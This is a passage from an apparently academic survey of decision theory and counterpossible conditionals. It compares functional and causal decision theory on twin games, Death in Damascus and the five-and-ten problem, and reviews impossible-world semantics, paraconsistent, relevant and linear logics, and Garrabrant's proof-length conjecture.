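With these payoffs, cooperating is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than three quarters of the time.

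The causal theorist's figures for the same game are still 2*p* and 2*p* + 1, but an agent that knows what it will do also knows *p*, which is 0.8 if it will cooperate and 0.2 if it will defect.

| What the agent does | What it gets on average | Value of the other action, setting only its own move | Value of the other action, setting the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
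| Defects | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The two methods give the same result for the action the agent takes and differ only on the action it does not take, so nothing that happens to the agent in this game could show it which method is right.

Causal decision theorists set only the agent's own move because nothing the agent does now will affect the opponent's. Whichever move the opponent makes, defecting earns 1 more point, so an agent that cooperates gives up a point. They accept that cooperators end up with more on average, but say this is because cooperators are lucky enough to meet more cooperative opponents, not because they chose well. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers this one of several situations in which it would be better to be irrational. Somebody who wants to build agents that cooperate with their twins can instead make each care about the other's payoff, and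 causal reasoning will then recommend cooperation.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The claim that defecting is better whatever the opponent does relies on comparing cases in which the agent's move changes and the opponent's does not, but whether to make that comparison is the point in dispute. They liken the comparison to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Levinstein and Soares (2020) similarly hold in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the correlation between twins is not spurious, so an agent should preserve that correlation when it imagines acting differently.

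The paper's title refers to a problem in which the values an agent assigns to his actions are unstable if he holds his opponent's move fixed. Death will come for a man tomorrow, in Damascus or Aleppo, and has predicted perfectly which city he will be in. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the man, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1,000. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he holds Death's location fixed there and calculates that going to Aleppo is worth $999,000. Once he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better by even more. Whichever city he settles on, he calculates that he would survive in the other, although he knows that Death would find him there too. If he instead changes the output of his decision procedure in his model, Death's location changes with his own, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

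Soares and Fallenstein concede to the causal theorist that if a programmer can rewrite one of two identical programs after the copying but before the game, she should make it defect, since her change will not affect the other. If she is writing the code that both will run, she should make it cooperate. A program that is partway through deliberating is more like the programmer in the second case, because the same deliberation is going on in both machines. Schwarz could still reply that the program controls only one of the machines.

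Setting the physical move has one clear advantage. A robot whose program returns 5 might still pick up the $10 bill if its arm malfunctioned, so the causal theorist supposes something unusual but possible. Supposing that the program itself returns 10 is supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the causal theorist is no better off, because in a deterministic world an agent can also physically take only one action. That is a fair answer to the complaint that agents can't control mathematical functions, but only the supposition about the program's output contradicts arithmetic.

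### The formula and what it leaves open

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) turns the idea of setting the algorithm into a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally have an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to represent its being true. They admit that they do not know how to define one. They therefore require the graph as an input and reuse Pearl's intervention:

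$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\underline{\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)}=a)\big)$$

The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of this very calculation. The agent can have such a variable without knowing its value.

The graph must show what else would change if the algorithm's output changed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something *subjunctively depends* on a function if it would change with the function's output. If two working calculators compute the same sum, both displays depend on that sum in this sense, even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the universe. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection, because painting one green would leave the other pink.

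Pearl explains how to discover causal structure by observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable account for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they are unsure whether it can be done within Pearl's framework. They also say that FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions.

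They still consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, in which case it could not have been false. FDT also needs much less than a general theory. It needs answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's procedure had a different output, and people seem able to answer those.

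The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false is exploring something that might be so. An agent that has worked out its own output is in the position of someone who supposes the conjecture false after reading a proof of it. Schwarz adds that when mathematicians do suppose something they can refute, such as a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including a contradiction. If FDT's supposition worked like that, every payoff would follow from every action. (He also doubts that beliefs revised by an impossible supposition would still obey the rules of probability.)

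### Finding the algorithm in the world

To draw a logical graph, an agent must first work out which parts of the world run its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code. A description of the world in terms of molecules does not specify which algorithms are running, so they have to be identified from it.

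A small version of this problem arises if U() calls B(), which is equivalent to A() but written differently. An agent that doesn't recognize the equivalence draws a graph with no arrow from its own output to the payoff. It then assigns both bills the same value, which is what it expects B() to return. If it instead gives A() and B() a common parent, it values the bills at 5 and 10.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical device runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm from ours. If it means the opposite, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation, even though nothing physical about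 the foreign calculator has changed.

This example alone is a weak objection to FDT, which needs dependence rather than sameness. On either reading, a different sum would have changed both displays. MacAskill expects the problem to arise for dependence too, and his case for this is stronger. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping links its states to the algorithm's, and very many mappings exist. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of them, supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. A defender of FDT has to exclude such mappings without excluding the predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no rule for doing this and say only that they are agnostic about what kind of thing a computation is.

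The difficulty is less severe for two programs on one computer, where the programming language defines the symbols. It is worst for people, because nobody has written down their algorithms.

### How far the change spreads

An agent that has found every copy of its algorithm still has to decide which other mathematical facts change along with the output. MacAskill argues that almost everything should change. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the rest of mathematics would have to be different, and so would the laws of physics that rely on it. He thinks the nearest such world would contain no atoms and nothing of value.

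Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer, since they compare the agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which can leave out nearly everything, and do not regard them as worlds. In a graph, each node takes its value only from its parents. An agent can set A() to 10 without deriving a contradiction from its code, because the intervention deletes the arrow from the code to the output. The graph avoids explosion this way, but what follows from the supposition is then determined by arrows that somebody has to choose, rather than by logic.

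In Troll Bridge, for example, PA proves that the proof-based agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. A graph of the situation could put the consistency of PA upstream of the agent's output. Setting the output to "cross" then doesn't change whether PA is consistent, and an agent that is 99 per cent sure PA is consistent can value crossing at 9.8. If the arrow runs the other way, setting the output to "cross" makes PA inconsistent, the bridge blows up, and crossing is worth −10. With physical events, the order in time usually shows which way an arrow should point, but neither of these two mathematical facts comes before the other.

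Programs that only resemble the agent are even harder to handle. Soares and Fallenstein ask about algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and about opponents that rely on an imperfect model of it. For example, a program D(), written by another team, might evaluate its options much as A() does but stop computing a little sooner. Its code does not refer to A(), but its moves have matched A()'s 80 per cent of the time over many earlier games. That record is consistent with two cases. If D()'s output would change along with A()'s at that rate, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If D()'s output would stay the same whatever A() does, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability that D() cooperates, so the agent should defect.

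An agent could hedge by giving each graph a probability. Cooperating is better by 0.2 in the graph with the connection, and defecting is better by 1 in the graph without it, so the agent should cooperate if it gives the connection a probability above five sixths. This is sensible if there is a fact about D() for the agent to be unsure of, but it doesn't help otherwise.

MacAskill makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, since most ways of predicting someone's choice involve nothing like running her algorithm. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only where she comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere statistical correlation and tells her to take both boxes. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the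 intuition in favour of taking one box never depended on how the predictor made its forecast. He also imagines a physical process that changes by tiny steps from a brute cause of both the choice and the money into a full predictor. At some step FDT's advice must change. The advice of any rule that compares two values changes at some point. In the 80 per cent game this happens at 75 per cent, where the two values are nearly equal, but when an arrow appears in a graph, the values themselves can jump.

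The change may also spread to other agents and other decisions. In an example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output on one problem leaves FDT's outputs on other problems fixed. If those outputs change too, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be good in another.

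One possible reply is that the variable the formula sets includes the agent's beliefs, graph and observations. The father had different beliefs and observations, so his choice was the output of a different variable, and on a strict reading it need not change. But Yudkowsky and Soares need a looser reading for their other examples. They want ten people to vote because each sees that the others reason as she does, and they want someone to go to the gym today because next week's decision will be similar. No two of those decisions have exactly the same inputs. A rule loose enough to connect the voters' decisions may well connect the father's and son's too, and nobody has stated one that separates the two cases.

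Changing the algorithm's output in the model can even change what the agent is currently observing. In an example from MacAskill, an agent must choose between two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left one, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. Under FDT, she should take the left box, because if her procedure returned "left" in this situation, the predictor's simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of reasoning for an agent who can see that a box is full and considers a hypothetical in which it is empty. MacAskill thinks that no plausible theory could recommend burning to death to save $100.

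Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, suspects that no single graph is right for every purpose. He proposes building graphs for particular applications, and perhaps letting artificial agents learn which ones earn the most across a range of typical situations. An agent playing against a twin would soon find that a graph with a shared node earns 2 a game and a graph without one earns 1. But it has to act on both graphs to learn this, and such exploration carries risks. It also learns only which graph earns more, not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Kocurek agrees that an account of how agents should judge impossible suppositions would be more satisfactory.

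Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an account would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so an agent with a method for working out how supposing A() = *a* affects any other program could apply that method directly to the environment and read off its payoff. This idea led them to look for proofs instead.

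## Impossible worlds and logics that tolerate contradiction

To replace the agent's logical graph, a theory of counterpossibles would have to distinguish true conditionals about impossibilities from false ones. *Vacuists* hold that every counterpossible is true, so they think there is no such distinction to make.

### The case for vacuism

Vacuism follows from the account of "would" that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The account uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. In an example from *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017), "If it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late" is true if the train is on time at all the closest possible worlds without snow. The closest worlds are those that otherwise differ least from the actual world in the relevant respects. If A() returns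 5, there is no possible world where it returns 10, so there is none where it returns 10 and some claim about U() fails. "If A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 10" is therefore true, and so is "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 0".

Williamson defends vacuism with a more general argument. He assumes that the truth of "if X were so, Y would be so" depends only on which possible worlds make X true and which of those also make Y true, because the conditional concerns only what holds if X does. When X is impossible, both sets of worlds are empty, whatever Y is, so all counterpossibles have the same truth value. Since "if X were so, X would be so" is surely true, all counterpossibles are true.

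Proofs by contradiction give Williamson further evidence. Suppose there were a largest prime *p*, and let *p*! be the product of all the whole numbers up to *p*. Then *p*! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to *p* divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than *p*. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime. Williamson objects that a theory that evaluates such conditionals in situations where this reasoning fails would make some of them false.

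Many counterpossibles sound false, which is evidence for the other side. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. This is impossible, yet it seems false that if he had done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Williamson explains this verdict by a rule of thumb that when we accept "if X were so, Y would be so", we reject "if X were so, Y would not be so". We accept that the children would not have cared, so we reject the claim that they would have. The rule works well when X is possible, but he thinks it misleads us here, where X is impossible. He compares the Hobbes claim to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but is true if there are no dolphins in Oxford.

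Berto and colleagues answer that Williamson's rule can't explain all the verdicts. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false, but someone who used the rule would reject one only after accepting the other.

An agent could still choose under vacuism, but it would need some reason other than truth to rely on "U() would have returned 10" rather than "U() would have returned 0", since both would be true. Williamson accepts this kind of distinction between true conditionals. He counts "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem, because nobody was entitled to assert it before the theorem was proved. Under Williamson's rule of thumb, when a supposition leads to both Y and not-Y, we accept whichever we derive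 first and reject the other. An agent with this habit would value the $10 at whatever payoff it derived first, like the agents that stop at the first proof they find and are misled by a spurious one.

### A counterexample from computability theory

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for a counterexample that does not depend on untrained intuition. It comes from *relative computability theory*, which studies what else an algorithm could solve if some given problem were solvable. Three problems that no algorithm can solve are enough to state it:

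- The *validity problem* is to decide which sentences of a standard logical language are logically valid.
- The *halting problem* is to decide which programs eventually stop.
- *Arithmetical truth* is the problem of deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true.

A computer with an oracle that correctly answers every question about validity could use those answers to settle questions about halting, but not about arithmetical truth. Textbooks introduce such results with counterfactuals. "If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, the halting problem would be too" is true, and "if the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, arithmetical truth would be too" is false. Both start from an impossible assumption, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides validity, and algorithms, as abstract objects, are usually thought to exist in every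 possible world or in none.

Jenny argues that if vacuism were right, every unsolvable problem would be reducible to every other, and the theory would lose its subject matter. He thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to draw that conclusion about an established science.

A vacuist could reply that the textbook sentences are really *strict conditionals*, which mean only that the "if" part can't be true without the rest. Adding more to the "if" part of a true strict conditional never makes it false. Jenny points out that it can make the textbook sentences false. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable and arithmetical truth would not. Adding to the "if" part that arithmetical truth is also decidable makes this sentence false.

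Another reply is that the sentences are about oracles. A device that happens to answer every question about validity correctly may be possible, even though no algorithm could do this, so "if we had such a device, we could answer questions about halting" need not be a counterpossible. Jenny objects that Hartley Rogers, in his 1967 textbook, appeals to an intuitive notion of reducibility before he introduces oracle machines, and uses it to show that a narrower definition leaves out some cases. This is good evidence that the intuitive notion came first, but weaker evidence that it concerns an impossible algorithm, since it might concern what one could work out from the answers, however one got them.

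*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* makes the related suggestion that non-vacuous counterpossibles are about knowledge. That reading would not help the agent with the two bills very much. "If A() had returned 10" would mean "if I learned that A() returns 10", so the agent would again need a belief conditional on something it may be certain is false.

### Worlds in which arithmetic fails

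In 1997 Nolan proposed keeping most of Stalnaker and Lewis's account but allowing the closest worlds to be impossible ones. Berto and colleagues set out a simple version, in which only some of the model's worlds are possible. At the possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" obey classical logic. At an impossible world, the model assigns true or false to each sentence directly, and no rule connects the value of "X and Y" with the values of X and Y. So for any list of sentences and any sentence not on the list, there can be an impossible world where everything on the list is true and the other sentence is false.

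To evaluate "if X were so, Y would be so" at a world, the model selects the worlds that are just like it except that X is true. The conditional is true if Y is true at all the selected worlds. Berto and colleagues discuss three conditions on the selection:

1. X must be true at every selected world. This guarantees that if X were so, X would be so.
2. If X is already true at the starting world, the selection must include that world. This guarantees *modus ponens*, the step from X and "if X, then Y" to Y.
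3. If X is true at some possible world, the selection must contain only possible worlds.

Condition 3, the *Strangeness of Impossibility Condition*, requires every possible world to be closer to a given possible world than any impossible world is. Ordinary suppositions, such as that a coin landed heads, then work as they did before. Kocurek credits the condition to Nolan and notes that functional decision theory violates it if the agent, when supposing that "my algorithm returns 10", must stay certain that it runs the same program. There are possible worlds where the agent runs a different program that returns 10, and the condition requires the agent to consider those before any world where its actual program returns 10.

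Now take A() to be one fixed program that returns 5. "A() returns 10" is true only at impossible worlds, including these two:

- **World K** keeps the payoff rule. A() returns 10 and U() returns 10.
- **World L** loses the payoff rule. A() returns 10 and U() returns 0.

If the model selects only World K, "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 10" is true and "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 0" is false. The untaken $10 then has a defined, non-trivial and reasonable value. If the model selects only World L, the $10 is worth 0 and the agent takes the $5. All three conditions hold either way. The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition doesn't rank K against L, because it only compares impossible worlds with possible ones.

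World K does seem closer, because it changes the output of A() and leaves the rule for U() alone. Berto and colleagues would explain this by saying that context determines what we hold fixed when we suppose something. They use the same idea to answer Williamson's argument about primes. In a proof, mathematicians hold fixed the facts about addition and multiplication, so the conditionals about *p*! + 1 are true. Someone discussing what would follow if there were a greatest number would not hold fixed that every number has a successor.

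In another of Nolan's examples, someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I answer 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got the sum wrong, and false that I would have got it right. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more subtractions give 0 = 1, so if I gave 0 right answers, I also gave 1. Berto and colleagues answer that this argument keeps the usual rules for subtracting from sums, and that we have no reason to keep them once we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13. To conclude that I was wrong, we need only the question, my answer, and the fact that 11 is not 13.

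Williamson's subtractions resemble the reasoning that makes a proof-based agent fail. If A() returns 10 and also returns 5, then 5 = 10, and the agent can derive any payoff in a few more steps. To avoid this, the agent should hold the text of U() fixed and ignore the run of A() that ends in 5. People in conversation understand such restrictions without stating them, but a programmer has to write them down, which again requires separating the agent from the rest of the world.

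Impossible worlds are also hard to calculate with because they are so unconstrained. Williamson objects that accounts like this give up elementary principles of conditional logic, such as the principle that if Y would be true on some supposition, everything that follows logically from Y would be true as well. Berto and colleagues keep this principle for possible suppositions but reject it for impossible ones, because together with classical logic it would make every contradiction imply every other. For example, it would follow that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining.

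In some impossible worlds, "A() returns 10" and "U() returns whatever A() returns" are both true but "U() returns 10" is false. This is a serious loss for the agent, because it can't work out the payoff from the supposition and the program text, so the model has to supply the payoff directly.

### Priest's Logic of Paradox

A *paraconsistent logic* weakens classical logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, but keeps many other rules of inference. Graham Priest, who co-wrote *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, published a well-known example, the *Logic of Paradox*, in 1979. He designed it for sentences such as "this sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true.

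In this logic a sentence has one of three values: true only, false only, or both true and false. "Not" swaps true only and false only, and leaves "both" unchanged. The values rank from false only at the bottom, through "both", to true only at the top. "X and Y" takes the lower of the values of X and Y, and "X or Y" takes the higher. An inference is valid if the conclusion is at least true (true only, or both) whenever every premise is.

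Suppose A() returns 5 and the agent supposes that it returns 10. We can treat "A() = 10" as both, since the supposition makes it true and the code makes it false. As before, X → Y is material implication, which means the same as "not X, or Y". One assignment of values settles what follows:

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| A() = 10 | both |
| A() ≠ 10 | both |
| U() = 0 | false only |
| U() = 10 | false only |
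| A() = 10 → U() = 0 | both |
| A() = 10 → U() = 10 | both |

The classical argument for "U() = 0" went from "A() = 10" to "A() = 10 or U() = 0", then used the theorem "A() ≠ 10" to rule out the first half. In the table, "A() = 10 or U() = 0" and the theorem are each true and false, but "U() = 0" is only false. The argument is invalid because showing that "A() = 10" is false no longer rules out that it is also true.

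The good argument fails in the same way. The sentences "A() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 10" are each at least true, but "U() = 10" is false only, so modus ponens is invalid for material implication. The agent avoids believing everything about the untaken action, but it also can't conclude that taking the $10 bill would yield $10, which it needs to know.

Switching to the Logic of Paradox would not have fixed the problem for the proof-based agents either. They compare conditionals without first supposing that the "if" part is true, and in this logic "A() ≠ 10" still implies "A() = 10 → U() = 0". An agent that has proved that it leaves the $10 can therefore still prove the spurious counterfactual.

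Writing the payoff rule as an equation, U() = A(), gets around the failure of modus ponens if the logic lets equals replace equals. The agent can then derive U() = 10 from A() = 10. But the supposition added a second output without removing the first, so A() = 5 is still true. The agent can therefore also derive U() = 5, which gives it two payoffs for the same bill.

### What a relevant conditional would add

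*Relevant logics* have a stronger conditional, X ⇒ Y, which requires a connection between X and Y. This conditional is not true just because X is false, and modus ponens is valid for it. If the text of U() contains the rule A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 10, the agent can use it to value the $10 at 10. The theorem "A() ≠ 10" by itself no longer implies A() = 10 ⇒ U() = 0.

That is real progress, since it excludes payoffs unrelated to the supposition. But arithmetic can connect the supposition to the wrong payoff. Suppose A() returns 10. It is a theorem that A() returns 5, so 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from each side gives 0 = 5. Since U() in fact returns 5, it follows that U() returns 0. Every step after the supposition uses it, so a ban on irrelevance doesn't exclude the argument. An agent whose rules for equality and subtraction use ⇒ could still prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. To block the proof,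 someone has to forbid the agent to use "A() = 5" or "U() = 5" under the supposition, or remove some of its arithmetic.

### Using each premise once

*Linear logic* treats premises as resources and restricts how often a proof can use each one, so a dollar spent on a candy bar is no longer available for gum. This suits a choice between two bills, because taking one uses up the chance to take the other. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* discusses an attempt to apply it to the five-and-ten problem.

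The agent begins with a resource called Start. One rule turns Start into $5 and a record that the agent took the $5 bill, and another turns Start into $10 and a record that it took the $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof that turns Start into as much money as possible. Each proof is a plan of action, and the best one takes the $10. No proof can use both rules, since there is only one Start.

Two further rules connect the choice with the agent's source code. The agent may infer that its program returns 5 from a record that it took the $5, and likewise for the $10. Both rules require a record, so the agent can't use them before it acts, and until then it can construct either plan.

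The proposer says the aim was to show how choices can exist, in some sense, within a precise mathematical framework where they match the output of a particular program, and that avoiding spurious counterfactuals was a side issue. A critic in the discussion doubts that avoiding them is a significant advantage. The critic thinks they arise only because people substitute the "if" of logic for the "if" of "what would happen if", so almost any other formal system would avoid them, and choosing between such systems requires philosophical arguments. The proposer points out that evidential decision theory also fails on the five-and-ten problem if the agent is certain of taking the $5. The critic concedes that the problem is broader than it had seemed, but still considers it hard only for particular systems.

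Linear logic does not remove explosion. If the agent somehow already knew that its program returns 5, it could plan to take the $10, infer that the program returns 10, and from the contradiction prove that it ends up with a million dollars. An agent that seeks the highest guaranteed payoff would then take the $10, so the assumption that its program returns 5 must be false. This is how the chicken rule works. The two values come from the rules for Start, which list the payoff from taking each bill. The restriction on premises only keeps the agent from using one bill to learn about the other.

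The restriction could even be harmful if it applied to facts about programs. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the agent has to use the fact "this program returns cooperate" twice, once for its own move and once for the copy's. The proposal avoids this problem by treating a program's output as an ordinary fact that a proof can use any number of times.

### Whether impossible suppositions can have probabilities

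An agent that weighs risks needs probabilities as well as truth values under its suppositions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that impossible suppositions allow this. When the agent supposes that its program returns 10, it presumably remains certain of elementary mathematics, such as the Peano axioms. If it were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, he says, all bets would be off. But the axioms imply that the program does not return 10, and any consequence of something certain is itself certain, so "A() ≠ 10" should have probability 1. The supposition also gives "A() = 10" probability 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1.

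Expected utility makes no sense with such numbers. If the agent gave probability 1 both to receiving $5 and to receiving $10, the usual sum would give the bill a value of 5 + 10 = 15, more than either payoff. Schwarz adds that Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximization from conditions on rational preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent under each supposition.

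Kocurek states the problem with an explicit contradiction. If the agent supposes "X and not X", the contradiction has probability 1. X and "not X" must each be at least as probable as the contradiction, so they also have probability 1. He thinks the difficulty comes from confusing what "not" means in the agent's thoughts with what it means when a theorist describes the agent and states the axioms of probability.

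His example is an intuitionistic logician, who does not accept "X or not X" as a general law. Write ∨ and ¬ for her "or" and "not", and ∪ and − for the theorist's classical ones. Suppose she gives X a probability of 0.6 and ¬X a probability of 0.3, and reserves 0.1 for cases where neither holds. Then

$$P(X\vee\neg X)=0.9,\qquad P(X\cup -X)=1$$

The agent's probabilities for X and ¬X do not add up to 1, but the theorist's axioms still hold, because −X means only that X is not true, and its probability of 0.4 and the probability of X do add up to 1. Likewise, after an agent supposes X ∧ ¬X, where "and" and "not" are the agent's own, that sentence can have probability 1 while the theorist's contradiction, X ∩ −X, has probability 0.

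This also answers Schwarz's version. The theorist assigns probability to situations in which the agent's sentences for the Peano axioms and its sentence "A() = 10" are all true. The axioms do not imply the negation of the supposition across those situations, so the probabilities stay coherent. The drawback is that the agent has stopped drawing at least one consequence of the axioms, and the reply does not determine which others it should stop drawing.

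As with Popper functions, coherence does not determine the value of taking the $10. Supposing it takes the $10, the agent can assign most of the probability to World K or to World L without breaking any axiom.

### Supposing that words mean something else

Kocurek suggests that when the agent supposes an impossibility, it changes the interpretation of the words in which it states the supposition. To evaluate "if X were so, Y would be so", it considers pairs made up of an interpretation and a possible world, picks reasonable pairs that make X true, and checks whether Y is true at them. "2 + 2 is 5" is impossible given what the words mean, but interpretations that make it true are easy to find.

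Such an account needs no impossible worlds. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that it yields the same logic as impossible worlds for a simple language of counterfactuals, although the two approaches diverge in richer languages. Kocurek thinks it also explains how people could know that a counterpossible is true, since they can reason about alternative interpretations of their words.

In the example of the two bills, the payoff depends on which interpretation the agent picks. Suppose it reinterprets "10" as a name for the number five. "A() returns 10" and "U() returns 10" are then both true, but the payoff is still five dollars. The agent does better to reinterpret "A()" as a name for a program that returns 10, both in the description of its own output and in the text of U(), which makes the payoff ten dollars. If it reinterprets "A()" only in the description of its own output, the payoff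 is still five dollars.

Kocurek admits that there are a vast number of possible interpretations and that context must select the reasonable ones, so "in a sense, the problem" remains. He claims only to have offered a method for starting on it.

Jenny objects to a similar proposal, which reads the conditional about the validity problem as a claim about the phrase "algorithmically decidable": if it had applied to the validity problem, it would also have applied to the halting problem. But the smallest change in the phrase's meaning would add only the validity problem. To explain why the phrase would also cover the halting problem, we have to appeal to the fact that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem, and the conditional was supposed to express that fact. An agent that reinterprets "A()" faces the same circularity. It should reinterpret a second program's name along with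 its own only if that program's output depends on the agent's, but the supposition was meant to reveal this dependence.

### Which consequences to believe

The value of an action not taken can depend on which impossible world counts as closest. Suppose U() returns the output of B(), a differently written program that is provably equivalent to A(), and both programs return 5. In one impossible world, A() returns 10 and B() still returns 5. Only one computation is faulty there, but the theorem that the programs agree is false. In another, both return 10, which preserves the theorem but requires a second faulty computation. Returning 10 is worth 5 if the closest world is the one with the fewest faulty computations, and 10 if it is the one that preserves the theorem. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about the prisoner's dilemma with a copy for much the same reason, and none of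 the logics in this section settles that disagreement.

Part of the explanation is that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), philosophers originally developed similarity accounts of closeness mainly to study which inferences with "would" are valid, not to determine which particular counterfactuals are true. The entry adds that attempts to use the accounts for that second purpose have drawn intense criticism, even where the suppositions are possible. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* observes that few people have tried to give a detailed account of closeness for impossible worlds, and argues that one of those attempts, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, has a counterintuitive result.

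Relative computability is a more hopeful case, because Jenny can take his ordering of worlds from the mathematics itself. The theory already establishes which problems reduce to which, and therefore what else would be decidable if a given problem were. This does not help with the two bills, because the theory compares problems that no algorithm can solve and treats all solvable problems as equally easy. Finding the output of A() is a solvable problem, and the agent needs to suppose that it has a different answer. To rank the worlds where it does, the agent would need a comparable theory of which mathematical facts depend on the output of a single finite computation.

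## Restricting which proofs count

A contradiction implies every statement, but deriving a contradiction from a false supposition can take a long proof. If an agent supposes that A() returns 10, it can prove from the text of U() in a few lines that the payoff is 10. To derive nonsense, it must also prove that A() actually returns 5 by tracing its execution, which may take millions of lines. Perhaps the agent can distinguish sensible consequences from nonsense by the length of their proofs, without a theory of which mathematical facts depend on which.

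If the trillionth digit of π is even, adding "the trillionth digit is odd" to PA gives an inconsistent theory. This example assumes that the digit is even and that the theory's shortest contradiction is a trillion lines long, because deriving it requires calculating the digit. A device calculates the digit and shows a red light if it is odd and a green light if it is even. The theory proves in ten lines that the light is red. It also proves that the light is green, but that proof needs about a trillion lines. If it were much shorter, combining it with the ten-line proof would give a contradiction shorter than the shortest one. So two incompatible conclusions can't both have short proofs. The supposition that the digit is odd also carries over to a second device with a different program, as long as there is a short proof that the two programs compute the same digit, so nobody has to specify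 a link between the devices.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

Garrabrant turned this idea into a conjecture at a decision theory workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in May 2015. He proposed that for any sentences φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. Most people at the workshop thought this had to be wrong, but after repeatedly failing to find a good counterexample, they started calling it the "trolljecture".

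He deliberately left three of its terms undefined. He could only illustrate the intuition behind "legitimate counterfactual consequence". For example, in Newcomb's problem "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who does take both. "Much shorter" could mean "half as long" until a counterexample makes the exact ratio matter. He also didn't fix a proof system, because φ → ¬ψ might have no proof in PA but a quick one in a slightly stronger system, and that quick proof might be the reason people reject ψ.

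In the five-and-ten problem, suppose A() returns 5 after a long computation. "If A() returns 10, U() returns 10" can be proved in a few lines, while proving the opposite conditional requires the whole computation, so the conjecture gives the $10 bill the right value. If A() is just the instruction "return 5", both conditionals have short proofs and the conjecture does not determine the value. It also fails to do so when a short proof by Löb's theorem shows that the agent leaves the $10, but U() needs a long calculation before it returns a value. Both conditionals then follow from that short proof, so their own proofs are about equally long.

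The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, and its converse looks false. A commenter's example starts from the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 (the product is 3276). Intuitively, if that equation held, 51 × 63 would be 63 less, or 3063. But a short calculation shows that 51 × 63 is 3213, so the opposite conclusion also has a short proof. The same problem arises with the output of a short program.

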